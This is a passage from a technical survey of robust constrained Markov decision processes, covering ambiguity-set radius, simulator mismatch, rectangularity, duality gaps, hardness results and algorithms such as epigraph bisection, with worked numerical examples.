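Neufeld and Sester's problem has no cost limit. When there is a cost limit, a larger radius can rule out every policy. For example, the earlier action with 20 clean trials has a nominal failure probability of zero. If success and failure are a distance of 1 apart, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every failure probability up to $\varepsilon$, so any radius above 0.10 forbids the action, even if it never fails. The exact 95% limit allows failure probabilities up to 0.139 and the $L_1$ bound allows them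 up to 0.33, so both forbid the action. To be permitted, it would need 29 clean trials under the exact limit and 220 under the $L_1$ bound.

If the learner has a zero-cost fallback, it can choose at random between the action and the fallback. With a radius of 0.139, it can take the action with probability 0.72, because the policy's worst-case expected cost is then 0.10. The learner loses some return but still has a feasible policy. Without a fallback, the robust problem has no solution.

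Long horizons lower the largest usable radius. In the vehicle example, the certified cost is $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a budget of 1, this controller is feasible up to a radius of 0.053 at $\gamma=0.95$, but only up to 0.010 at $\gamma=0.99$. A designer who finds no feasible policy may be tempted to reduce the radius until one appears, but the radius then reflects the budget rather than how wrong the kernel might be.

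### Sampling error and simulator mismatch

Suppose a learner estimates its nominal kernel $\hat P_n$ from $n$ runs of a simulator with kernel $P_{\text{sim}}$. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(\hat P_n,P^\star)\le W_1(\hat P_n,P_{\text{sim}})+W_1(P_{\text{sim}},P^\star).$$

The first term on the right is sampling error, which shrinks as the simulator runs longer. The second is the mismatch between the simulator and the real system, which stays the same. If the radius accounts only for sampling error, it eventually becomes smaller than the mismatch, and the uncertainty set excludes the true kernel. With a mismatch of 0.01, $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=1$, the possible excess cost approaches 0.19 as the simulator runs longer.

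More simulation can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.03 in the simulator and 0.12 in reality. After 20 simulated trials, the exact upper limit on the failure probability is at least 0.139, so the learner rejects the action. After 1,000 simulated trials with about 30 failures, the limit is about 0.04 and the learner approves it.

Ramani bounds how much worse the robust policy is than the best policy for the real system, with a separate term for each of the two errors. One term grows with the radius, and a designer can let it shrink to zero as data accumulate. The other depends only on the mismatch. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) separates the errors in the same way for a retailer deciding how much stock to order.

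A larger radius can cover the mismatch, but simulator data cannot show how large it has to be. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) checks how often certificates hold on test batches and keeps doubling the largest radius tested until they hold often enough. It avoids a maximum radius that shrinks as the sample grows, because that limit could exclude the radius needed to cover a persistent model error. The check can detect a mismatch only if the test batches come from the real system.

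Without such data, the designer has to set the bound on model error from domain knowledge, which *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) allows as an alternative to confidence intervals. Suppose an engineer judges that the simulator's failure probability is within 0.05 of the real one. Adding 0.05 to the simulated limit of 0.04 gives 0.09, and the learner approves the action. But the true difference is 0.09, so the action is over budget, and no number of further simulated trials would reveal the error.

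## Why assume rectangularity, and what does it cost?

Besides the radius, a designer has to decide which errors can occur together. Most of the ambiguity sets discussed so far use a separate ball for each state and action, so any error in one state can occur alongside any error in another. In real systems, errors often share a cause. A worn tyre, for example, changes how a car responds on every road. Ignoring such links makes robust planning tractable, but it can overstate the worst-case cost.

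### Finding the worst case one state at a time

An ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ is $(s,a)$-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets for each state and action, and $s$-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets for each state:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s}.$$

A member of $\mathcal P_s$ specifies the transitions for all actions in state $s$ together, so an $s$-rectangular set can link the transitions of different actions within a state. A test for $s$-rectangularity is whether combining any two kernels from the set, using the first in some states and the second in the rest, always gives a kernel in the set.

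Grand-Clément explains why this property matters by treating the worst case for a fixed policy as its own MDP. An adversary moves through the same states as the learner, and its action in state $s$ is to choose a member of $\mathcal P_s$. As in an ordinary MDP, its choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. Dynamic programming, with the robust Bellman update described earlier, can therefore find the worst kernel one state at a time.

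### Why the best policy may flip a coin

The robot in the earlier example must take the left or the right corridor when one of them is obstructed. Under an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, both corridors are obstructed in the worst case, so every policy has a worst-case expected cost of one collision per trip. An $s$-rectangular set can encode that only one is obstructed, so that a trip ends in a collision with probability $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right. Always going left still has a worst-case expected cost of 1, but flipping a coin has an expected cost of 0.5 for every $p$.

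The best mix of actions need not be even. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément with $\gamma=0.5$, the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, and guarantees a return of 0.85. Always taking the same action guarantees no positive return. Randomization here protects against uncertainty about the kernel, whereas a constrained MDP can require it even when the kernel is known, to use the whole budget.

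If the obstruction never moved, the robot could also learn which corridor is open. Grand-Clément proves that if the uncertainty set is convex, closed and $s$-rectangular, some policy that ignores history is optimal, so learning has no value in the worst case. In the corridor example, a convex set that contains $p=0$ and $p=1$ also contains $p=0.5$, under which the corridors are equally bad and the robot learns nothing from experience. Memory can help if the set contains only $p=0$ and $p=1$. In a similar example with $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of 2.37, and one that learns from its first step guarantees 4.29.

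### What happens without rectangularity

With general uncertainty sets, even evaluating a fixed policy is computationally hard. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, restate a theorem of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that, for sets defined by linear inequalities, deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case cost exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard.

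Grand-Clément gives a short proof of NP-hardness, adapted from Goh and colleagues. A vehicle moves between $n$ towns along existing roads and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The ambiguity set contains every kernel under which the probabilities of entering each town add up to 1. This condition links the towns and ensures that the vehicle returns home after at most $n$ steps on average. Its discounted return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, or 1.54 for ten towns and $\gamma=0.9$. The worst case equals this bound only if some tour visits every town exactly once before returning home, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

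*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) identifies exactly when dynamic programming works in general. Whatever costs are assigned to the transitions, the uncertainty set must contain a single kernel whose transitions are the worst in every state at once. The paper proves that, among closed, convex sets, only $s$-rectangular ones meet this condition. $(s,a)$-rectangular sets are a special case.

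If an uncertainty set is not $s$-rectangular, dynamic programming solves the problem for its rectangular hull, the smallest $s$-rectangular set that contains it. The answer is safe because enlarging the set cannot lower the worst-case cost, but it may be too pessimistic.

### One unknown parameter in two states

Suppose a delivery vehicle drives along stretch A and then stretch B. On each stretch it drifts to the left with an unknown probability $\theta$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to the right. There is a wall on the left of A and on the right of B, and each scrape costs 1. The expected cost is

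$$\theta+(1-\theta)=1.0$$

for every possible $\theta$. The rectangular hull allows a different $\theta$ on each stretch. The worst value is 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, which gives

$$0.3+0.9=1.2.$$

With a budget of 1.1, a planner using the hull rejects the route, although every possible vehicle would stay within budget. If there is no other route, it reports that the problem is infeasible. A planner that simply minimizes worst-case cost would choose a detour with a guaranteed cost of 1.15, which is 15% more than the route really costs.

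Sharing a parameter creates a gap between the true worst case and the rectangular one when a value that makes one state worse makes another better. If both walls were on the left, there would be no gap, because the worst $\theta$ would be 0.3 on both stretches and both worst cases would be 0.6.

### Credible regions lose the same information

A Bayesian planner makes the same mistake if it builds a credible region for each state and combines them. Suppose the posterior for $\theta$ is uniform between 0.1 and 0.3. The cost in A is at most 0.295 and the cost in B is at most 0.895, each with 97.5% confidence. Adding these gives a 95% bound of 1.19 on the total, which is over the budget of 1.1. But the total is 1.0 with posterior probability 1. A planner that samples $\theta$ and evaluates the whole route would get 1.0 every time, because each sampled kernel uses the same $\theta$ in both states.

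Separate Dirichlet posteriors are uncorrelated, but the product of their regions is still more conservative than necessary. In the earlier example with ten independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, guarding each state separately required a margin of $25.8\sigma$ where $5.2\sigma$ was enough. A single 95% ball has a radius of $4.28\sigma$, and the worst total within it is $4.28\sqrt{10}\,\sigma$, or $13.5\sigma$, so giving up rectangularity closes about 60% of the gap. Li and colleagues note that with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets are non-rectangular ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate.

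Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets are far too large, based on their volume. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest cube around it, and the share shrinks exponentially with the dimension. But the difference in volume exaggerates the difference in the worst case. For a sum of ten equally weighted errors, the worst case in the cube is only $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times the worst case in the ball.

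### Limiting how many states deviate

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed uncertainty sets in which only a few states can deviate from the nominal kernel. If each of ten states could add 0.2 to the cost, allowing at most two to deviate reduces the worst-case increase from 2.0 to 0.4. These sets belong to the larger class of $k$-rectangular sets, in which fixing the transitions in some states leaves at most $k$ different sets of possible transitions for the others. With a limit of two deviations, $k$ is 3, because the possibilities for the remaining states depend only on whether zero, one or two deviations have already occurred. The planner adds this count to the state and uses dynamic programming on the larger problem.

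According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, the method requires a finite horizon and a decision-maker who observes the realized transition probabilities. A learner that sees only the next state cannot distinguish a deviation in those probabilities from an unlucky transition, so it cannot count the deviations.

A limit on deviations also has to match how the system fails. For the delivery vehicle, a planner could take $\theta=0.2$ as nominal and let one stretch deviate by up to 0.1. The worst case is then 1.1, exactly on budget. However, any vehicle with $\theta\neq0.2$ deviates on both stretches and is outside the set, so the planner would reach the right decision by luck.

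### Building transitions from shared factors

Factor models represent the common cause directly. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each next-state distribution as a weighted average of $r$ factors,

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^r u^i_{s,a}\,w_i,$$

where the weights $u^i_{s,a}$ are known and each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states. The set is $r$-rectangular if each factor may vary independently of the others. Different states can share a factor, so their transitions can be linked. For rewards that do not depend on the next state, robust value iteration finds an optimal policy efficiently, and some optimal policy is deterministic. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that their policy had both a better worst case and a better nominal return than the policy for an $s$-rectangular set.

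Any such improvement must come from how the factor model restricts the transitions within each state, not from the links between states. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that, under the same condition on rewards, every policy has the same worst case over an $r$-rectangular set as over the set's rectangular hull. The worst version of a factor is the one that makes bad next states most likely. Which next states are bad does not depend on the current state, so the same version of each factor is worst for every current state.

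In the delivery vehicle example, suppose the possible next states are "left" and "right". A and B then share the factor $(\theta,1-\theta)$, but the cost depends on the next state, so dynamic programming still gives 1.2. The designer could instead attach the cost to a "scraped" state, but A and B would then need two factors that move in opposite directions, which $r$-rectangularity does not allow.

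### Searching a linked set directly

Li and colleagues keep the linked set and search it for the worst kernel. One of their algorithms repeatedly changes the kernel in the direction that raises the policy's cost, adds random noise to escape local optima, and moves the result back into the set. It approaches the true worst case, but the number of steps it needs can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. This growth isn't a problem for a single $\theta$ but becomes one when the whole transition kernel is uncertain.

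A faster algorithm leaves out the noise. At each step, it approximates the cost as a linear function of the kernel, finds the worst kernel in the set for that approximation, and moves part of the way toward it. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach tolerance $\varepsilon$. If every state can be reached from every other under all kernels in the hull, the kernel $\hat P$ that it returns satisfies

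$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)-J_c(\pi,\hat P)\;\le\;\delta_d\,(2\varepsilon+\delta_{\mathcal P}).$$

Here $\delta_d$ is the largest ratio between a state's visit frequencies under any two kernels in the hull. $\delta_{\mathcal P}$ measures non-rectangularity as the most the linear approximation's worst case can rise when the hull replaces the set. It is zero for $s$-rectangular sets.

The algorithm may miss the worst kernel and so understate the worst-case cost, whereas dynamic programming on the hull may overstate it but never understates it. To certify a budget, a planner therefore has to add the error bound to the algorithm's cost. For the delivery vehicle, the algorithm finds the correct cost of 1.0. Ignoring discounting, $\delta_{\mathcal P}=0.2$ and $\delta_d=1$ give an error bound of 0.2, so the certified cost is 1.2, the same as for the hull.

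Li and colleagues also improve the policy by alternating between evaluating and adjusting it. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ policy updates, each of which needs an accurate evaluation. The final policy is close to the best memoryless policy, although a policy with memory may do better for linked sets.

Kumar and colleagues study one particular shape, a single ball around the whole nominal kernel $\bar P$, with distance measured in an $L_p$ norm. All states share one radius $\beta$, so a larger error in one leaves less for the others. They divide the ball into infinitely many $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, each of which allocates the radius differently, and show that the worst kernel has the form

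$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\bar P(s'\mid s,a)-b(s,a)\,k(s').$$

The same pattern $k$ shifts probability from good next states to bad ones everywhere, and $b(s,a)$ determines how strongly it applies. The worst-case return is then

$$J_r(\pi,\bar P)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle x,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle},$$

where $v$ is the policy's nominal value function, $x$ counts its expected discounted visits, and $v_b$ is its value function with $b$ in place of the reward. The numerator is large when the errors occur where the policy often goes and the shift in probability loses a lot of value. The denominator accounts for how the shift changes later visits.

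A binary search finds the maximum, but each round requires maximizing $\|Ax\|$ over nonnegative vectors $x$ of limited length, for a known matrix $A$, which is NP-hard for general matrices. For $p=2$, Kumar and colleagues use an approximation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. In their tests, it found kernels with much lower returns than random search did in the same time. A general-purpose optimizer did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. The approximation can miss the maximum, which would make the guaranteed return too high.

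The ball must also be small enough that no probability in it becomes negative. If the nominal kernel gives a fall zero probability, as the loading-dock robot's does, the radius must be zero. A ball doesn't help with the delivery vehicle either. If a ball around $\theta=0.2$ is large enough to include $\theta=0.3$, it must allow the scrape probability to rise by 0.1 in A and fall by 0.1 in B. It then also allows both to rise by 0.1, which again gives 1.2. To exclude that case, the set would have to be an ellipsoid that is narrow in the direction where both probabilities rise together.

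### When states really can vary separately

A rectangular set is the right model if the dynamics can change unpredictably between visits. For example, if the delivery vehicle's load can shift between the two stretches, then $\theta$ can be 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B. The expected cost can then actually reach 1.2, which exceeds a budget of 1.1.

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for convex, closed $s$-rectangular sets, allowing the kernel to change over time does not raise the worst-case cost of a policy without memory. A planner that uses such a set is therefore also protected against changing dynamics. If the dynamics are fixed, the planner gives up performance for protection it doesn't need.

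Random variation between visits does not by itself justify a rectangular set. If $\theta$ varies with gusts of wind and is drawn independently on each stretch from the same distribution, the expected cost depends only on that distribution's mean and is still 1.0. The rectangular worst case is realistic only if the mean can differ between A and B.

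## Why is a robust constraint harder than a robust objective?

A planner with a budget has to control both a policy's worst-case return and its worst-case cost. In a robust constrained MDP, it solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

Dynamic programming solves this problem for rectangular sets when there is no budget, and linear programming solves it when there is a single known kernel. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, point out that neither method works when the problem has both a budget and an uncertain kernel. The combination is difficult because the kernel with the lowest return is usually not the one with the highest cost.

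### One policy, two worst kernels

Suppose a machine earns 1 for each step it runs, but running also wears it out. With $\gamma=0.5$, total discounted time is 2, and the budget allows at most 1.9 of it to be running time. At each step the machine can request service with probability $q$, and the workshop grants a request with an unknown probability $g$ between 0.25 and 0.75. Service takes one step. The expected discounted running time is

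$$J_r=J_c=\frac{4}{2+qg}.$$

Return and cost are the same quantity here, but their worst cases are at opposite ends of the range of $g$. The return is lowest when the workshop grants most requests ($g=0.75$), and the cost is highest when it grants few ($g=0.25$). To stay within budget at $g=0.25$, the machine has to request service with probability $q=0.421$. Its guaranteed return is then 1.727, the value at $g=0.75$. If $g$ were known and high enough for the machine to meet the budget, it could run for exactly 1.9.

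The usual way to handle a budget is to charge a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of cost. With a known kernel, this gives the Lagrangian

$$J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi,P)-d\big),$$

which is, apart from a constant, the return of an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. In the robust problem it becomes

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\Big(\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)-d\Big).$$

The two terms now use different kernels, so no single MDP has this return. Making them share the kernel that minimizes the combined reward $r-\lambda c$ gives an ordinary robust MDP, but its value can exceed the guaranteed return. For the machine with $\lambda=2$ and $q=0.421$, the worst shared kernel is $g=0.25$, which gives a combined value of 1.9, while the guaranteed return is only 1.727.

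### The duality gap

For each nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the planner can find the policy with the highest Lagrangian. The lowest of these values over all multipliers is the dual value, and it is never below the true optimum. If the two are equal, strong duality holds, and the planner can search for the right multiplier instead of handling the constraint directly.

For a known kernel, the proof that there is no duality gap relies on return and cost being linear in the policy's expected discounted visits $x(s,a)$. If a learner randomly picks one of two policies at the start of a run and follows it throughout, the resulting $x$ is a weighted average of the two policies' visits. Some policy that randomizes at every step has the same $x$. The achievable pairs of return and cost therefore form a convex set, which rules out a gap.

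With several kernels, the same policy has a different $x$ under each. Suppose the machine draws one of two rules at the start: with probability 0.55 it never requests service, and with probability 0.45 it always does. Its worst-case running time is 1.9, within budget, and its guaranteed return is 1.755. A machine that randomizes at every step would need $q=0.421$ to match this mixture at $g=0.25$ and $q=0.373$ to match it at $g=0.75$. Because $q$ must be the same in both cases, it can guarantee a return of only 1.727. The dual value is 1.755, which leaves a gap of 0.027.

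The example above adapts the two-state, two-action counterexample in Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. With the paper's numbers, the problem has no solution because it requires a discounted service time of 1 and no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. The example above requires only 0.1, which can be met, and the gap is nonzero.

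Whether strong duality holds depends on which policies the learner may use. Ma and colleagues consider policies that randomize at every step, the standard class for constrained MDPs. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) recovers duality by letting the learner draw a deterministic policy at the start of each episode. For a fixed kernel, the expected return and cost are linear in the probabilities of drawing each policy. The worst-case cost over kernels is then convex in these probabilities and the worst-case return is concave, so standard duality theory applies if some mixture of policies is strictly within budget.

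With the larger class, the budget applies to the average over the rules that might be drawn, not to each rule. In 55% of runs the machine never requests service and runs for the full 2. That may be acceptable for a fleet of machines, where the average matters, but less so for a single machine that draws its rule once. The number of deterministic policies to mix can also be very large. Zhang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for one class of uncertainty, but also find that a popular family of iterative methods, which works for robustness and for constraints separately, cannot tractably solve the combined problem.

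Grand-Clément proves strong duality for robust MDPs without constraints. If the uncertainty set is convex, compact and rectangular, the optimal value is the same whether the policy or the kernel is chosen first. The proof applies a minimax theorem to a single value function, state by state. It doesn't carry over to a robust constrained MDP, which has two value functions, each with its own worst-case kernel.

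### Even feasibility can be hard to decide

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether any policy meets the constraints of a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even when the ambiguity set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

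The planning problem has a state for each variable in the formula, where the policy's action sets that variable to true or false, and a separate cost function for each clause. The worst-case kernel for a clause's cost sends the learner to that clause, where it picks one of the clause's three variables. The cost stays within budget only if that variable's value satisfies the clause. The same actions have to work for every clause, so a policy can meet every budget only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

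Tolerating small violations doesn't make the problem easier. With $\gamma=0.9$ the budget in this construction is 8.18, and if the formula has no solution, every policy exceeds at least one budget by 0.37 or more.

With rectangularity, evaluating a fixed policy is easy, unlike in the non-rectangular case, but searching for a policy is hard. When the kernel is known, linear programming can handle any number of constraints. The hardness proof needs as many constraints as the formula has clauses, however, so it doesn't settle whether a problem with a single constraint is hard.

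This kind of hardness is less damaging to safety than hardness of evaluation. An algorithm may return a poor policy or wrongly conclude that none is feasible. But if the uncertainty set is rectangular, the designer can compute the returned policy's worst-case cost and reject the policy if that cost exceeds the budget.

### Early heuristics and the primal-dual method

Two papers introduced the combined problem, but neither guaranteed that its method would find a good policy. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, put worst-case values into the ordinary policy gradient formula for the Lagrangian. Later work, as Ma and colleagues recount, showed that this does not give the gradient of the worst-case value, so the method is not guaranteed to converge. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with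 Model Misspecification*, trained simulated robots to stay within constraints when their dynamics change, as they might through wear or a badly calibrated sensor.

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a primal-dual method with a convergence proof. It alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which rises when the worst-case cost is over budget and falls when it is under. Their main example is a contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-\delta$ and is otherwise whatever an adversary chooses. The worst-case expected value is then simple to compute:

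$$(1-\delta)\times\text{nominal average}+\delta\times\text{value of the worst state}.$$

Like a total variation ball, this set allows a jump to any state, however far away.

Their proof shows that the method converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, but that point may not be the best policy. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues show how far off it can be. In their example with two kernels, one is worst for the objective and the other for the constraint. A change of action that improves the objective under the first kernel worsens the constraint under the second, and the two gradients cancel. For any discount factor, they construct a problem where the Lagrangian has a local optimum that is worse than the best policy by at least

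$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ this is 1.69, while the total cost of a run cannot exceed 10. The trap can occur even at the multiplier that solves the dual problem, so finding that multiplier does not remove it.

### Bisection on the return

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues avoid the price altogether. They use the epigraph form of the problem, which looks for the highest return target $y$ that some policy can guarantee while staying within budget. They minimize costs throughout, but in terms of reward their method works as follows. For a given target, it looks for the policy with the smallest worst shortfall,

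$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\Big\{\,y-\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P),\;\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P)-d\Big\}.$$

If the smallest value is zero or less, the target is achievable and the method raises it; otherwise, the method lowers it. Each round halves the remaining range, so with $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, ten rounds find the best target to within 0.01. The search does not rely on duality, so for the machine it would settle on 1.727.

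To reduce $\Delta_y$, the method takes a gradient step only on whichever of the return or the cost misses its limit by more. The paper, published at a machine learning conference in 2025, claimed that this finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ worst-case evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee, the first of its kind for robust constrained MDPs, is wrong. The paper now has an erratum, but the conference abstract still states the original result.

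The bisection is sound, and the error is in the proof that gradient steps cannot get stuck at a poor policy. That proof assumes that the smallest value over a set of gradients equals the smallest value over all their weighted averages. This fails for the gradients $-1$ and $1$, which each give a direction of improvement, because their average is zero and gives no direction.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also construct a small problem in which the method fails. It has three states, one of them costly, two actions and two possible kernels. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the first action and 0.505 for always taking the second. Mostly taking the second action and occasionally the first is even worse, because under one of the kernels the first action leads to a state where the second action leads to the costly state. Small gradient steps from the policy that always takes the second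 action therefore never leave its neighbourhood.

This example has no budget, and its set is not rectangular. With a budget, several worst kernels can conflict even in a rectangular set, because return and cost may miss their limits by the same amount under different kernels. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that gradient steps reach the best policy if each policy has only one worst kernel and the starting distribution covers every state. Their bound on the number of steps is again of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, but it also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

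### Switching between return and cost

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, rectified robust policy optimization, uses neither a Lagrange multiplier nor bisection. It stores the highest worst-case return among the policies it has found within a tolerance of the budget. When the current policy exceeds the budget by more than the tolerance, the algorithm updates it to reduce the worst-case cost. When the policy is within budget but its worst-case return is too far below the stored value, the algorithm updates it to raise that return.

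After $T$ steps, the expected shortfall in return is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+c,$$

where $c$ is the diameter of the ambiguity set, the largest total variation distance between two of its kernels at any state and action. The tolerance for exceeding the budget has the same form. More computation reduces the first term but not the second, so the method permits larger violations when the designer asks for protection against more kernels. Ma and colleagues' first version left out $c$, and they added it after an online discussion of the paper brought an error in the proof to light.

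The constant in front of $c$ can be large. The tolerance must exceed

$$\frac{2\ell c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\ell$ measures how strongly the states that a policy visits depend on the kernel. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value in their experiments, this is $20{,}000\,\ell c$, although with rewards between 0 and 1 the total cannot exceed 100. A designer could lower the budget in advance by the size of the tolerance, but only if the tolerance is smaller than the budget. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained only on the nominal kernel should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the robust updates help.

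Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) use a similar switch in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. Their algorithm reduces the worst-case cost while any constraint is violated and raises the worst-case return once all constraints hold. They state a stronger guarantee, that the algorithm finds a feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. Halving $\varepsilon$ would then take four times as many iterations, compared with sixteen times under the rate originally stated for the epigraph method.

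The 3-SAT construction uses a finite, rectangular set, and evaluating a policy takes polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all problems of this kind in a number of iterations polynomial in their size. Ganguly and colleagues' guarantee must therefore either exclude some of these problems through its assumptions or contain a constant that can grow extremely large.

All of these guarantees assume accurate worst-case evaluation. The epigraph analysis requires estimates with error of order $\varepsilon^2$, and Ma and colleagues require error of order $1/\sqrt T$. Dynamic programming can provide such estimates for common rectangular sets, but learning them from samples takes additional work. For one family of sets, Ma and colleagues need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples per evaluation, and so $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in total. They also assume that every policy, under its worst-case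 kernel, visits every state with at least some minimum probability.

### Training the adversary

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, learn the worst transition kernel alongside the policy. The policy takes steps that raise the Lagrangian, and an adversary changes the kernel to lower it. Both use mirror descent, a gradient method that can measure step size in a way suited to probabilities. Learning the kernel removes the need for a separate evaluation routine, but the certificate then depends on how well the adversary finds the worst kernel.

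The adversary must choose a single kernel for the whole Lagrangian. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is moderate, it may choose a kernel that lowers the return even though another would exceed the budget, as in the machine example when $\lambda<1$. If $\lambda$ can grow without limit, the adversary eventually chooses a kernel that exceeds the budget. A final check should therefore search separately for the kernel with the highest cost.

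Bossens and Nitanda prove that when the learner must rely on samples, the error after $T$ iterations shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many iterations. They report significant improvements over baseline policy optimization algorithms in robustness tests.

### What the experiments tested

The experiments differ in whether the test dynamics come from the set that the learner trained on.

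| Experiment | Dynamics in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with five constraints (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues) | Worst of the five kernels used in training | Epigraph method found feasible policies with low objective cost; averaging the Lagrangian method's policies did not give a feasible one |
| The same, with a Kullback–Leibler ball | Worst kernel in the training ball | Epigraph method again succeeded; the Lagrangian method found no feasible policy |
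| Grid world with obstacles (Ma and colleagues) | Moves sometimes slip, unlike in the deterministic training environment | Rectified method took a longer, safe path; the non-robust method took the shortest path, which can break the limit when moves slip |
| Mountain Car with a speed limit (Ma and colleagues) | Gravity raised from 0.0025 to 0.003 | Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity; the rectified method had much lower cost under the higher one |

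The first two experiments compare optimizers. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds, and the epigraph method did well in every setting even though its general guarantee is false. This may be because the kind of local optimum in the constructed example is rare in random problems. However, the test used the same uncertainty set as training, so it could not detect a radius that was too small. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) has the same limitation. It converts the problem into an augmented robust MDP and reports better learning efficiency and safety than existing methods, but its learning curves show the worst-case values the algorithm optimizes.

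Ma and colleagues' tests are closer to a real mismatch. They trained with a ball around the nominal transition probabilities, then changed a physical property of the environment. In the grid world, the limit on expected cost was 0.2, and each collision with an obstacle or the boundary cost 1, so even a modest chance of slipping can make the short path unacceptable. The comparison with a non-robust learner shows that some protection helped, but not whether the ball's radius was right.

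Ma and colleagues compared robust methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. A robust learner with no constraint ran fastest but exceeded the limit. Among the constrained methods, the rectified method earned more reward than the primal-dual one. In a separate comparison, keeping the best acceptable policy made results much less variable than choosing one at random from those found during training.

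The Mountain Car comparison tests a single change in gravity, an increase of only 20%. Finding out how the method behaves when the radius is wrong would require holding the radius fixed and increasing gravity until the policy exceeded its budget.

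## Can an ensemble of neural networks stand in for a posterior?

Most of the Bayesian methods described so far count transitions between finitely many states. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Learners for such systems usually predict the next state with a neural network, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large network's weights. The usual substitute is a deep ensemble, a few networks trained separately to predict the same dynamics.

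### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe the standard version, called a probabilistic ensemble. Each member $e$ starts from different random weights and learns from its own resampled copy of the recorded transitions. For a given state and action, it outputs a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ for the next state $s'$. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

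$$\frac{(s'-\mu_e)^2}{2\sigma_e^2}+\frac12\log\sigma_e^2.$$

The first term penalizes errors that are large for the predicted variance, and the second discourages a large variance everywhere. With $E$ members and an average prediction $\bar\mu$, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\frac1E\sum_e\sigma_e^2+\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2.$$

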